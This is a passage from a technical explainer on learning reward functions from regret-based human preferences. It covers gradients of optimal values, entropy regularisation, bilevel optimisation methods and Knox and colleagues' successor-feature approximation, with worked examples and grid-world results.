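where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the optimal values under $\hat r_w$. The learner now has to differentiate optimal values.

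This is easier if the policy stays fixed. The value of a fixed policy $\pi$ is an expected discounted sum of rewards, and neither the policy nor the transitions depend on $w$. The derivative of the sum is therefore the sum of the derivatives:

$$\nabla_w V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \nabla_w \hat r_w(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, derive the corresponding formula for a policy's expected return.

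A change in $w$ can affect $V^*$ by changing the rewards along the best route and by changing which route is best. But if one policy is strictly better than all the others in a finite task, it remains the best after a small enough change in $w$, and only the rewards along its route matter. The gradient of $V^*$ is then the formula above with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi$. Economists call this result the envelope theorem. The gradient of $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same sum, except that the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi^*$.

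Each step of a segment requires comparing the future that follows the action taken with the future that follows the optimal action. When a person prefers a segment more often than the model predicted, the update raises the estimated rewards in the futures that follow the segment's actions and lowers them in the futures that would have followed the optimal actions. These changes cancel where the two futures are the same.

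If nothing is left to chance, most of these futures drop out. The deterministic formula for regret contains only the values of a segment's first and last states and the rewards in between, so

$$\nabla_w\, \text{regret}_d(\sigma) = \nabla_w V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\, \nabla_w \hat r_w(s_t,a_t) - \gamma^n\, \nabla_w V^*(s_n).$$

A segment of 50 steps then needs two simulated futures instead of a hundred.

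### An example in which the best action switches

Suppose an agent in state Y can choose "stop", which ends the episode, or "go", which leads to state X. Both actions give a reward of 0. In X, "left" gives a reward of $w_1$, "right" gives $w_2$, and either one ends the episode. There is no discounting. A person compares the two one-step segments from Y and prefers "go" to "stop".

If the current estimate is $w = (1, 2)$, the best plan is to go and then turn right, so $V^*(Y) = V^*(X) = 2$. Going has a regret of 0 and stopping has a regret of 2. The model gives the person's choice a probability of logistic(2) = 0.881, so the error factor is −0.119. The value of "go" depends only on $w_2$, because an optimal agent would turn right. The loss gradient is therefore −0.119 on $w_2$ and 0 on $w_1$, so the update raises only $w_2$.

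Under partial return, by contrast, both segments have a reward of 0, so each is preferred with probability 0.5 whatever $w$ is, and the gradient on both parameters is 0. Under that model, the person's choice of "go" gives no information about what lies beyond X.

Now let $w = (2.1, 2)$. The best action at X is "left", the probability is logistic(2.1) = 0.891, and the gradient is −0.109 on $w_1$ and 0 on $w_2$. The loss changed only slightly, from 0.127 to 0.116, but the whole gradient moved from $w_2$ to $w_1$. The gradient jumps when $w_1$ passes 2 because the value of X is $\max(w_1, w_2)$, which has a kink where the two are equal. The gradient doesn't exist at the kink, but software still returns a number there, usually by picking one of the tied actions or splitting the gradient between them.

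Ties do no harm if the tied policies have the same expected sum of reward gradients, as when two actions lead to the same state with the same reward. Harmful ties are rare during training because two learned values seldom match exactly. They are common at the start, though, because all policies are tied if the learner begins with every reward at 0.

The example also shows that the loss can have separate valleys. It is 0.127 at both $w = (2, 0)$ and $w = (0, 2)$ but 0.313 at their midpoint, $(1, 1)$, so it is not convex. Choosing "go" implies that something good lies beyond X, and gradient descent attributes this to whichever action already has the higher estimated reward. It will raise $w_2$ indefinitely from $(1, 2)$, and $w_1$ from $(2, 1)$. Only further comparisons can correct a wrong guess. Gradient descent on the regret loss therefore has no general guarantee of finding the best reward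 function, even when rewards are linear and nothing is random.

When Knox and colleagues trained with regret, using stored policies instead of exact planning, training was unstable and the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked. They kept the reward estimate with the lowest loss and did not determine what caused the spikes. Their approximation switches between policies, which could explain them, but so could a learning rate that was too high.

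### Smoothing the switch with entropy

Entropy regularisation removes the kink. It adds a bonus to the reward at every step, equal to a temperature $\alpha$ times the entropy of the policy, which is a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$, and the maximum in the value of a state becomes a smooth function:

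$$V^*_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q^*_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the regularised optimal policy is unique and that its values are differentiable in the reward, including in tasks with infinitely many states and actions. The gradient formulas keep their form, with the regularised optimal policy generating the futures. The entropy bonus adds no term to the gradient because the policy already maximises the expected sum of reward and entropy bonus, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on that sum.

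With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w = (2.1, 2)$, the agent at X goes left with probability 0.73. The gradient is now −0.078 on $w_1$ and −0.029 on $w_2$. As $w_1$ rises past 2, the gradient shifts gradually from $w_2$ to $w_1$. A lower temperature brings the values closer to the originals but makes this shift steeper, so updates near a tie need to be smaller.

Regularisation also changes the preference model slightly. The regularised advantage equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, so an action has zero regret only if the policy always chooses it. When two actions are equally good, each has a regret of $\alpha \log 2$, or about 0.07 in this example. A long segment can therefore accumulate regret without containing a mistake. The effect is small at a low temperature, but the temperature becomes part of the assumption about how people choose. Hejna and colleagues use the same identity to fit the policy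 directly to the preferences, which avoids the gradient of optimal values.

### A planning problem inside every update

For an exact update, the learner solves the task for the current $\hat r_w$, uses the optimal values to compute the regrets and $P$, and follows the optimal policy from the segments' states to add up reward gradients. The update changes $w$, which makes the solution out of date.

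The learner has to plan only once per update, because one solution serves every comparison scored under the same reward estimate. Large batches therefore reduce the amount of planning, but the number of updates is still high. Knox and colleagues trained their regret model for 5,000 passes through the data. If solving a simulated robot task once took a million steps of experience, 5,000 exact updates would take five billion steps.

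The learner also needs gradients from planning, not just a policy. For a large reward network, each gradient has millions of entries, so storing one for every state is impractical. The learner can instead simulate futures from the states in the segments and differentiate the summed rewards, but this requires a simulator that can start in any of those states. A physical robot can't easily replace the simulator because it is hard to return it to a state such as the middle of a fall.

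Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, use a recursion that avoids long simulations. The expected sum of reward gradients obeys the same equation as an ordinary value, with the gradient in place of the reward:

$$G(s,a) = \nabla_w \hat r_w(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[G(s',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi^*(\cdot \mid s').$$

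A program can learn $G$ from single transitions, much as it learns $Q$. However, the output has one entry for each reward parameter, so this is practical for a small reward model but requires a lot of computation for a large one.

### What goes wrong when the plan lags behind

An obvious way to save computation is to keep using an old plan for a while. Suppose the dataset from the example contains a second comparison, in which the person at X preferred "left" to "right". At $w = (1, 2)$, this comparison has a gradient of −0.731 on $w_1$ and +0.731 on $w_2$. One update of step size 1 on both comparisons moves the estimate to about $(1.73, 1.39)$, so the best action at X is now "left".

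A learner that hasn't replanned still assumes that the agent turns right. For the comparison between "go" and "stop", it computes a gradient of −0.200 on $w_2$, but the correct gradient is −0.150 on $w_1$. This comparison therefore raises the reward for "right", the action that the person rejected at X, and cancels about half of the reduction from the other comparison. Under the old plan, X also has a value of 1.39 while "left" is worth 1.73, so "left" gets a regret of −0.34. True regret can't be negative, and the argument that preferences identify the optimal policies relies on its minimum being zero.

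Entropy regularisation makes these errors smaller, but they affect gradients more than values. For example, if $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w = (2.1, 2)$ again, and the learner still has the policy from an earlier tie, it turns left half the time instead of 73% of the time. Its estimate of the value of X is only 0.6% too low, but the share of the gradient it assigns to $w_1$ is about a third too low, and the share for $w_2$ is nearly twice what it should be. In general, when values are smooth, a small policy error $e$ produces a value error of order $e^2$ but a gradient error of order $e$, so a policy with nearly correct returns can still give gradients that are too inaccurate for learning rewards.

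### Re-solving, warm starts and alternating updates

Inverse reinforcement learning faced this problem earlier. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, look for the reward function that makes an expert's recorded actions most probable, assuming that the expert follows the entropy-regularised optimal policy. The log-probability of an action under that policy is its regularised $Q^*$ minus $V^*$, so the learner is in effect minimising the regret of the demonstrations. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

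$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_w \hat r_w(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_w \hat r_w(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Each gradient step raises the rewards that the expert collects and lowers those that the current optimal policy collects. This is a bilevel problem because the outer problem of fitting the reward contains an inner problem of finding the best policy for that reward.

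Solving the inner problem from scratch after each reward update adds no bias apart from planning errors, and it is the sensible choice for a small grid. A warm start reduces the work by starting from the previous solution. In value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its successors, every sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, values that start at zero can be wrong by 10, and 88 sweeps bring the error below 0.001. If the last update changed no reward by more than 0.01, the old values are wrong by at most 0.1 and 44 sweeps are enough, so the warm start only halves the work. A warm start has another drawback in a robot task, where the old policy may have stopped visiting places that the new reward makes attractive.

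Zeng and colleagues go further with ML-IRL, which alternates one improvement of the policy with one update of the reward, without finishing the inner problem first. Such methods are called single-loop. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022), a paper on the same algorithm, acknowledges that with an inexact inner solution, the reward update can point far from a direction that improves the fit.

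ML-IRL controls this risk by changing the reward slowly. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the regularised $Q$ values after update $k$. Zeng and colleagues show that

$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + 2L\,\lVert w_k - w_{k-1} \rVert,$$

where $L$ limits how fast those values can change with the parameters. The policy improvement shrinks the old error, and the reward update adds a new one. If the reward keeps moving by the same amount, the bound on the error settles at $2L/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount. Since $L$ itself grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, going from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $\gamma = 0.99$ makes this bound a hundred times larger. Tasks with long horizons may therefore need much slower reward updates.

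With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for a run of $K$ updates, the bounds on the average policy error and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. For nonlinear rewards, the result guarantees only convergence to a point where the gradient is zero. It also assumes exact values for the current policy at each step. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) gives guarantees for a similar single-loop method that estimates these values from a finite expected number of samples.

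In their robot simulations, Zeng and colleagues chose a middle course between taking a single policy step and fully solving for the policy. They warm-started the policy and value networks, trained them for ten episodes, and then updated a small neural reward network once. From a single expert demonstration, the version whose reward depended on states and actions reached 80% to 98% of the expert's score on five tasks. The best competing reward-learning method did about as well on most of them, so the main achievement is learning a neural reward with a policy that had not fully adapted to it. A version whose reward depended only on states also transferred to a simulated ant with two disabled legs, where it scored 188, compared with 320 for training on the true reward.

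ML-IRL would be harder to apply to preferences, because the segments being compared start and end in the middle of a task. Demonstrations start where the task starts, so ML-IRL can run its policy from there. The bound on the lag would still hold for preferences, because it depends only on how the policy improves and how far the reward moves. Zeng and colleagues also guarantee that the method reaches the best estimate when rewards are linear. This stronger guarantee would not hold for preferences, because it requires a loss without separate local minima. Even with demonstrations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the likelihood of a finite set loses this property when transitions are random, although a related min-max objective keeps it.

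### Differentiating through the policy

Other bilevel methods calculate how the optimal policy itself shifts when the reward changes. If $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters and $J$ its expected return, implicit differentiation gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dw} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\theta} J\big]^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{w\theta} J.$$

The matrix in brackets, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the return. For a policy network with 10,000 parameters, it has 100 million entries, and the method has to invert it or approximate its inverse. PARL, a 2024 algorithm, took this approach. Gaur and colleagues point out that its guarantee requires the inner problem to be strongly convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, and that the problem of finding a good policy generally isn't.

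The exact gradient of the regret loss on a fixed dataset doesn't require this matrix, because the loss depends on the policy only through the best achievable values, and the envelope theorem removes the effect of small shifts in the policy. In PARL's setting, however, people compare clips from the policy being trained, so changing the reward changes the policy and therefore the clips they see. The gradient has to include this effect on the clips. The same would be true for regret if the learner kept collecting comparisons from its current policy and the gradient had to account for their changing distribution.

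*Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) describes how later work avoids second derivatives, either with penalties or with the known formula for the regularised optimal policy. Gaur and colleagues use a penalty, training one policy to maximise return under the current reward and another to maximise that return minus $\sigma$ times the outer loss. Part of the gradient for the reward is the difference between the two policies' expected reward gradients, divided by $\sigma$. A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the bias but amplifies the noise in this difference. The number of samples needed to bring the average squared gradient below $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-3}$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about eight times as many samples.

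Saxena and colleagues use the formula for the regularised policy instead, and the number of samples they need grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-2}$, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many. The bias from not fully solving the inner problem shrinks exponentially with the number of policy updates per reward update. Some bias remains if the policy network can't represent the ideal policy or the value network can't represent its values. The proof also assumes that a policy with a nearly zero gradient is nearly optimal, and that the optimal policy the algorithm follows changes smoothly with the reward. They note that this optimal policy might otherwise jump, as it does at X without regularisation.

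Work on general bilevel problems has advanced quickly in 2026, but most of it assumes an easier inner problem than policy learning. Pan and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*, give a single-loop method that uses only first derivatives, and prove that no such method can improve on how fast its computation grows as the tolerance shrinks. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives a method that makes one small update to each inner problem per iteration, using batches of constant size. Both methods assume strongly convex inner problems, so their guarantees don't carry over to policy learning. *A Nearly Optimal Single Loop Algorithm for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2024) notes that even in this easier setting, single-loop methods can't guarantee a good inner estimate at every iteration.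 Its own algorithm takes several inner steps before the alternating updates begin.

| Method | Work per reward update | Source of bias | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-solving | One complete planning problem | None if planning is exact | That of ordinary gradient descent, if values are smooth |
| Warm start | A shorter planning problem | None if run to the end, lag if cut short | Same as re-solving if run to the end |
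| Alternating updates (Zeng and colleagues) | One policy improvement | Lag, which grows with the reward step | Gradient approaches zero; best fit for linear rewards with demonstrations |
| Implicit differentiation | Inner solution plus second derivatives | Errors in the inner solution and the inverse | Needs a strongly convex inner problem |
| Penalty (Gaur and colleagues) | Several updates to two policies | Grows with $\sigma$ | About $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples |
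| Formula for the regularised policy (Saxena and colleagues) | Several updates to one policy, plus $G$ | Unfinished inner solution, limited networks | About $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples |

Apparently nobody has yet used any of these methods to learn a neural reward function from regret-based preferences. Saxena and colleagues use partial return in their preference formula, although they say the method accepts other preference models. The closest proposal comes from Knox and colleagues, who suggest pausing reward learning now and then to find a good policy for the current estimate and add it to their stored policies.

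Alternating updates look like the best method to try first. They have already worked with neural rewards in robot simulations, and the regret loss on a fixed dataset doesn't need implicit differentiation or penalties. A deterministic simulator that can restart from any state would reduce the work to simulating two futures per segment, and entropy regularisation would smooth the switches. The learner should also occasionally check its gradients against those from a fully solved plan, since good returns alone don't show that the plan is accurate enough.

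## Approximating regret with stored policies and successor features

Knox and colleagues planned before training began so that they wouldn't have to plan inside every update. They solved the task for many randomly chosen reward functions and stored a summary of how each resulting policy behaves. During training, they estimated the optimal values for the current reward estimate from whichever stored policy would do best under that estimate.

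The summaries are successor features. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced them for agents that face a series of tasks in one environment, where only the reward changes. A learner whose reward estimate changes thousands of times faces much the same problem.

### Summarising a policy

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known reward features. Each transition has a vector of features $\phi(s,a,s')$, and

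$$\hat r_w(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w.$$

In the delivery game, for example, a feature could be 1 when the van enters a brick cell and 0 otherwise, and its weight would be the penalty for brick. Knox and colleagues used six features, which matches the game's six sources of reward: ordinary road, brick, coins, roadblocks, the destination and sheep.

The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted amounts of each feature to expect when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

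$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big].$$

The weights don't depend on the policy or on chance, so they can move outside the expected value. The policy's value is then a dot product:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w.$$

Suppose a policy drives the van over four ordinary road cells and one brick cell, past one coin, to the destination. Without discounting, its successor features are 4 for road, 1 each for brick, coins and the destination, and 0 for roadblocks and sheep. Under the game's true rewards, the policy is worth $-4 - 2 + 1 + 50 = 45$. If the learner's estimate of the brick reward falls from −2 to −5, it can recompute the value as 42 without simulating the route again.

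Averaging $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ over the actions that the policy takes in $s$ gives a version for states, $\psi^{\pi}(s)$, and $V^{\pi}(s) = \psi^{\pi}(s)^\top w$.

When the reward is linear, $\phi$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights. Successor features are therefore the expected sums of reward gradients, $G$, from the last section, computed for a stored policy instead of the optimal one. They obey the same recursion, so any method that can evaluate a policy can compute them, one feature at a time. The stored successor features provide both the values and the gradients that an update needs.

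### Using the best stored policy

The stored policies probably don't include an optimal one for the current weights. But no policy can be worth more than the optimal one, so the value of each stored policy is a lower bound on the optimal value, and the largest of these is the best available estimate:

$$\tilde V(s) = \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s)^\top w, \qquad \tilde Q(s,a) = \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w.$$

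Barreto and colleagues used the second maximum to choose actions. In each state, their agent takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q$, a rule they call generalised policy improvement. They proved that, starting from any state, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy. It can do better than all of them by following different stored policies in different parts of the environment.

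The researchers tested the rule on a simulated agent that collected objects in four rooms while the value of each type of object kept changing. Over 250 tasks, it earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions and also improved at reaching eight others. That agent used neural networks for the successor features, so the method doesn't require a table of states. It did need the right reward features, and the researchers supplied these as the distances to all twelve targets.

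Knox and colleagues use the two maxima only to estimate values, which has weaker guarantees than using them to choose actions. In the example from the last section, an agent in state Y can stop or go to X, where turning left gives a reward of $w_1$ and turning right gives $w_2$. Suppose the only stored policy is "go, then left" and $w = (1,2)$. An agent using generalised policy improvement turns right at X, because right gives 2 and left gives 1, so the combined policy earns 2. But $\tilde Q(Y,\text{go})$ is only 1, because the stored policy would turn left after going. To estimate the value of "go" as 2, the learner would have to compute the successor features of the combined policy. That takes less work than full planning, but the combined policy changes with the weights.

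### Algorithm 1

Knox and colleagues' procedure, which they call Algorithm 1, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of policies.
2. Compute and store each policy's successor features for states and for state-action pairs.
3. For each comparison, compute $\tilde V$ and $\tilde Q$ at every step under the current weights, and use them in the regret formula in place of $V^*$ and $Q^*$.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, and repeat from step 3.

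In practice, they replaced each maximum with a softmax-weighted average. If $v_i$ is the value of stored policy $i$, then

$$\tilde V = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)},$$

where $T$ is a temperature. An average can't exceed the maximum, so this is still a lower bound on the optimal value. They set $T$ to 0.001, at which a policy that is better by 0.01 gets about 22,000 times as much weight. The average is therefore almost identical to the maximum except very close to a tie. Even there, the gradient is only slightly off: with two policies, it gives the better one a weight of at most 1.10 and the worse one at least −0.10.

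Implementations of the algorithm should compute the weights with the exponential, $\exp(v_i/T)$. Knox and colleagues' paper has $v_i^{1/T}$ instead, presumably by mistake. At this temperature, each value would be raised to the power 1,000, so a policy with value −30 would get more weight than one with value 20.

As long as the best stored policies stay the same, the number inside the logistic function is the dot product of $w$ with a fixed vector. The algorithm is then ordinary logistic regression, with one input per reward feature and a convex loss. The inputs change when a different stored policy becomes the best, which can give the loss more than one local minimum.

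Each update takes little computation. With 70 policies and six features, one value estimate takes 420 multiplications, and a pair of three-step segments needs 12 estimates. A pass through all 1,812 human preferences takes about nine million multiplications, which a modern computer does in a fraction of a second. Learning with partial return is even faster because it needs no value estimates.

### What happens when the right policy is missing

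Both $\tilde V$ and $\tilde Q$ are too low if they are wrong at all, but regret is the difference between them. Let $e_V$ and $e_Q$ be the amounts by which they fall short. The estimated regret of a step is

$$\tilde V - \tilde Q = (V^* - Q^*) + e_Q - e_V,$$

which can be too high or too low.

If the only stored policy is "go, then left" and $w = (1,2)$, both $\tilde V(Y)$ and $\tilde Q(Y,\text{go})$ are 1. The estimated regret of going is 0, which is correct, but the estimated regret of stopping is 1 instead of 2. The model therefore gives a person's choice of "go" a probability of 0.731 instead of 0.881. The gradient is −0.269 on $w_1$, so the update raises the reward for turning left. The exact gradient would have raised the reward for turning right.

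The mistake can also go undetected. With a step size of 1, six such updates raise $w_1$ from 1 to 2.09. Turning left is then the best action under the learned weights, and the stored policy is optimal for them. If the person's true weights are $(1,2)$, the learned weights are wrong, but checking the stored policy against them would not reveal the error. A direct comparison of left and right at X would correct the weights, but preferences between "go" and "stop" never will.

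With a different stored policy, the estimated regret can be negative, which is impossible for true regret. Suppose the learner has only "stop at Y, right at X". This policy is worth 0 at Y, so $\tilde V(Y) = 0$. But if the agent goes first and then follows the policy, it turns right at X, so $\tilde Q(Y,\text{go}) = 2$. The estimated regret of "go" is therefore $0 - 2 = -2$.

The error in $\tilde V(Y)$ has no effect when the person compares "go" with "stop", because both segments start at Y and $\tilde V(Y)$ cancels, leaving the probability and gradient correct. The error doesn't cancel when the segments start in different states. For example, going at Y and turning right at X are both optimal, so the regret model should predict a tie, but with the false regret of −2 it gives "go" a probability of 0.881. If the person then answers that the two are equally good, the learner lowers $w_2$, even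 though the answer was consistent with its existing weights.

The learner can prevent negative regrets by setting $\tilde V(s)$ to the highest $\tilde Q(s,a)$ over all actions. This is still a lower bound on the optimal value and is never lower than the original estimate. In the example, it gives $\tilde V(Y) = 2$ and a regret of 0 for "go". But this doesn't help when the only stored policy turns left, because then $\tilde Q(Y,\text{go})$ is too low.

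For deterministic tasks, the errors take a simpler form. With exact maxima, $\tilde Q(s_t,a_t) = \hat r_t + \gamma\tilde V(s_{t+1})$, so the states in the middle of a segment cancel as they do in exact regret. Without discounting, the error in a segment's regret is

$$e_V(s_n) - e_V(s_0).$$

If every stored policy takes the same unnecessary detour just before the destination, the estimated values at the start and end of a segment fall short by the same amount, and the regret is still correct. The method can therefore use stored policies that are far from optimal, as long as the shortfall is about the same at both ends. If two segments start in the same state, their start errors cancel and only the errors at the two end states remain, which is another reason to show people pairs with a common starting point.

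### How Knox and colleagues built their set

To create each reward function, Knox and colleagues drew six weights at random from nine values between −50 and 50. They found its optimal policy with value iteration, splitting ties between optimal actions evenly, and kept the policy if its successor features were new. They stopped after 300 draws in a row produced no new successor features. For the delivery task, this yielded 70 reward functions out of 531,441 possible weight combinations.

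The stopping rule is fairly strict. If the missing policies made up 1% of random draws, 300 repeats in a row would have only about a 5% chance of occurring. But a policy that is rare among random rewards can still be the one a person wants.

Knox and colleagues then made the problem harder by removing every stored policy that was optimal for the true reward, since a real project would be unlikely to have such a policy in advance. Without those policies, the approximation underestimates the values of at least some states under the true weights, so the true weights may no longer give the lowest loss. After training, the researchers computed the final driving policy by running value iteration on the learned reward, rather than taking it from the stored set, so the approximation could harm the policy only by distorting the learned weights.

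They also needed a discount factor slightly below 1. Under some of the random rewards, the best policy is to drive around forever, and without discounting its successor features would be infinite. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a van that circles endlessly on ordinary road has a successor feature of 1,000 for road, compared with perhaps ten for a van that drives straight to the destination.

Knox and colleagues trained the weights with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, at a learning rate of 0.5. These settings could explain the recurring spikes in the loss, because Adam can move a weight by about 0.5 in one update even when the gradient is small. If the estimated reward for road rises from −0.9 to 0.1 over two updates, the value of the endlessly circling policy rises from −900 to 100, more than the destination is worth in the true game. Its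 successor features then replace those of a sensible route in many of the value estimates at once. Lowering the learning rate or limiting the size of each update would be a simple test of this explanation.

Keeping the weights with the lowest loss worked for six reward features, and Knox and colleagues saw no overfitting. For a larger reward model, they recommend measuring the loss on preferences held back from training. Both losses depend on approximate regret, which can be wrong or even negative. Where exact planning is possible, it makes sense to recompute the loss exactly for the few best candidates. The researchers also tuned the settings of both preference models with artificial labels generated from the true reward on the delivery map, which a real project couldn't do.

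### Choosing policies with less waste

In the example with Y and X, three policies are enough for any weights: go and turn left, go and turn right, and stop at Y. The stopping policy covers the case where both rewards at X are negative. Larger tasks need many more policies, and random draws are an inefficient way to find them. The delivery task required at least 370 rounds of planning, of which at least 300 produced no new policy.

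Barreto and colleagues give a bound that can guide the choice. If a stored policy is optimal for weights $w_j$, then under the current weights $w$ its value falls short of the optimal value by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\lVert w - w_j \rVert,$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector. The reason is that switching between the two rewards changes any policy's value by at most half this amount. So a new policy is most useful when $w$ is far from all the stored weights. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding one only when the distance exceeds a threshold, or replacing the nearest one when memory runs out.

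The bound is a weak guarantee for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.999$, feature vectors of length 1 and weights a distance of 1 apart, it allows a shortfall of 2,000, or 40 times the reward for making the delivery. The distance between weight vectors can also be misleading, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it is better to compare the vectors' directions.

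Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, choose each new task by finding where the best stored policy could fall furthest short of optimal. With two features whose weights add up to 1, each stored policy's value is a straight line when plotted against one weight. The best stored value follows the top line, with a corner wherever one policy overtakes another. The largest gap between the best stored value and the true optimal value lies at one of these corners or at an end of the range, so the algorithm trains its next policy there. When none of these points can be improved, the set contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights.

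In a submarine game on a grid of 110 cells, three stored policies were enough for generalised policy improvement to reproduce every policy in the complete set. On a simulated robot arm with four features, Alegre and colleagues' algorithm solved the problem after five policies, while choosing tasks at random had not matched it after 15.

A regret learner can't directly reuse these savings. The three submarine policies produce good behaviour when combined, but their separate values may be too low, so the learner would also have to evaluate the combined policies and store their successor features. Alegre and colleagues measure performance from the usual starting states, whereas preference segments can begin anywhere, including in states that a good policy never visits. They also use only non-negative weights, so a learner that doesn't know which features are bad must search a larger space.

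*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) proposes a much smaller set, with one policy per feature, each seeking its own feature and avoiding the others. The delivery game would need six policies instead of 70. However, the paper's guarantee requires deterministic transitions and no discounting. It also concerns the combined policy's return, so six policies could still give poor estimates of regret. The approach performed poorly in Alegre and colleagues' discounted version of the four-room task.

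A single neural network could also replace the list. It would take the weights as an extra input and output the successor features of the policy suited to them, so the learner could enter its current weights. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls such networks universal successor feature approximators. The value estimates would no longer be guaranteed lower bounds, though, because the network can overestimate successor features for weights it hasn't trained on.

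Besides pausing to add policies during training, Knox and colleagues suggest using a regular grid of weights or imitating demonstrations. They expect a diverse set of policies to work best, especially if some do reasonably well under the rewards that arise during training. Adding policies during training seems the most practical, because it requires planning only for rewards the learner considers. It should start early. In the example, planning at $w = (1,2)$ would find the right turn immediately, but planning after six misguided updates would only confirm the left turn.

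### Results in random grid worlds

Knox and colleagues first tested the algorithm with artificial labels in 100 random variants of the delivery game, with maps of up to 150 cells. Each segment had a random start and three random moves. The researchers labelled one copy of the data with the regret model and another with the partial return model, then used each model to learn a reward function from its own labels. They counted a result as near-optimal if the final policy scored above 0.9, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1.

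| Preferences | Both near-optimal | Only regret | Only partial return | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| 30 | 66 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 88 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

With 30 preferences, learning from regret was near-optimal in 83 worlds and learning from partial return in 73. Learning from regret reached 90 worlds with 100 preferences, while learning from partial return needed 1,000 preferences to do the same. The difference in returns was statistically significant at every dataset size except three preferences, with or without noise in the labels. The result without noise is useful because, with noise alone, regret's advantage might have come only from producing more consistent labels.

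Regret probably has the advantage because three random moves seldom reach the destination. When they don't, a partial return label contains no information about the reward there, but a regret label does, because regret depends on where the van could go next. Results with longer segments support this explanation. In 30 of these worlds, Knox and colleagues varied the length from one to 20 steps. Partial return improved considerably with length when the labels had no noise, and at 20 steps it did about as well as regret or slightly better. Regret showed little or no improvement. Its advantage in sample efficiency may therefore be smaller for projects that use long clips.

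Each model in the comparison also learns from labels that fit it perfectly. When the researchers swapped the labels, the partial return model learned better from regret labels than the regret model did from partial return labels. The regret model may therefore be more sensitive to people who don't follow its assumption. Knox and colleagues were not worried by this because real people's choices fit regret better than partial return, but those choices don't fit regret exactly.

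With 3,000 preferences, regret still fell short in four worlds. The stored policies, the unstable training and unlucky sets of segments could all be responsible. The maps were small enough for the researchers to repeat the experiment with exact regret and measure the approximation's effect, but they reported no such comparison.

### Results when outcomes depend on chance

The next test used five-by-five grids with a safe exit worth 50 and one or more risky exits that gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. Each learner had 3,000 artificial preferences. The table shows how many of the ten grids each learner solved near-optimally.

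| High and low payment | Average | Regret | Partial return, no noise | Partial return, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Regret succeeded in every case, with or without noise in its labels. Partial return failed because the order of the outcomes doesn't show whether the risk is worth taking, as in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action. Noise didn't help in the second row because the gaps are so large that the labeller would almost never make a mistake. The success with noise in the last row is therefore surprising, and it may depend on where gradient descent happened to stop.

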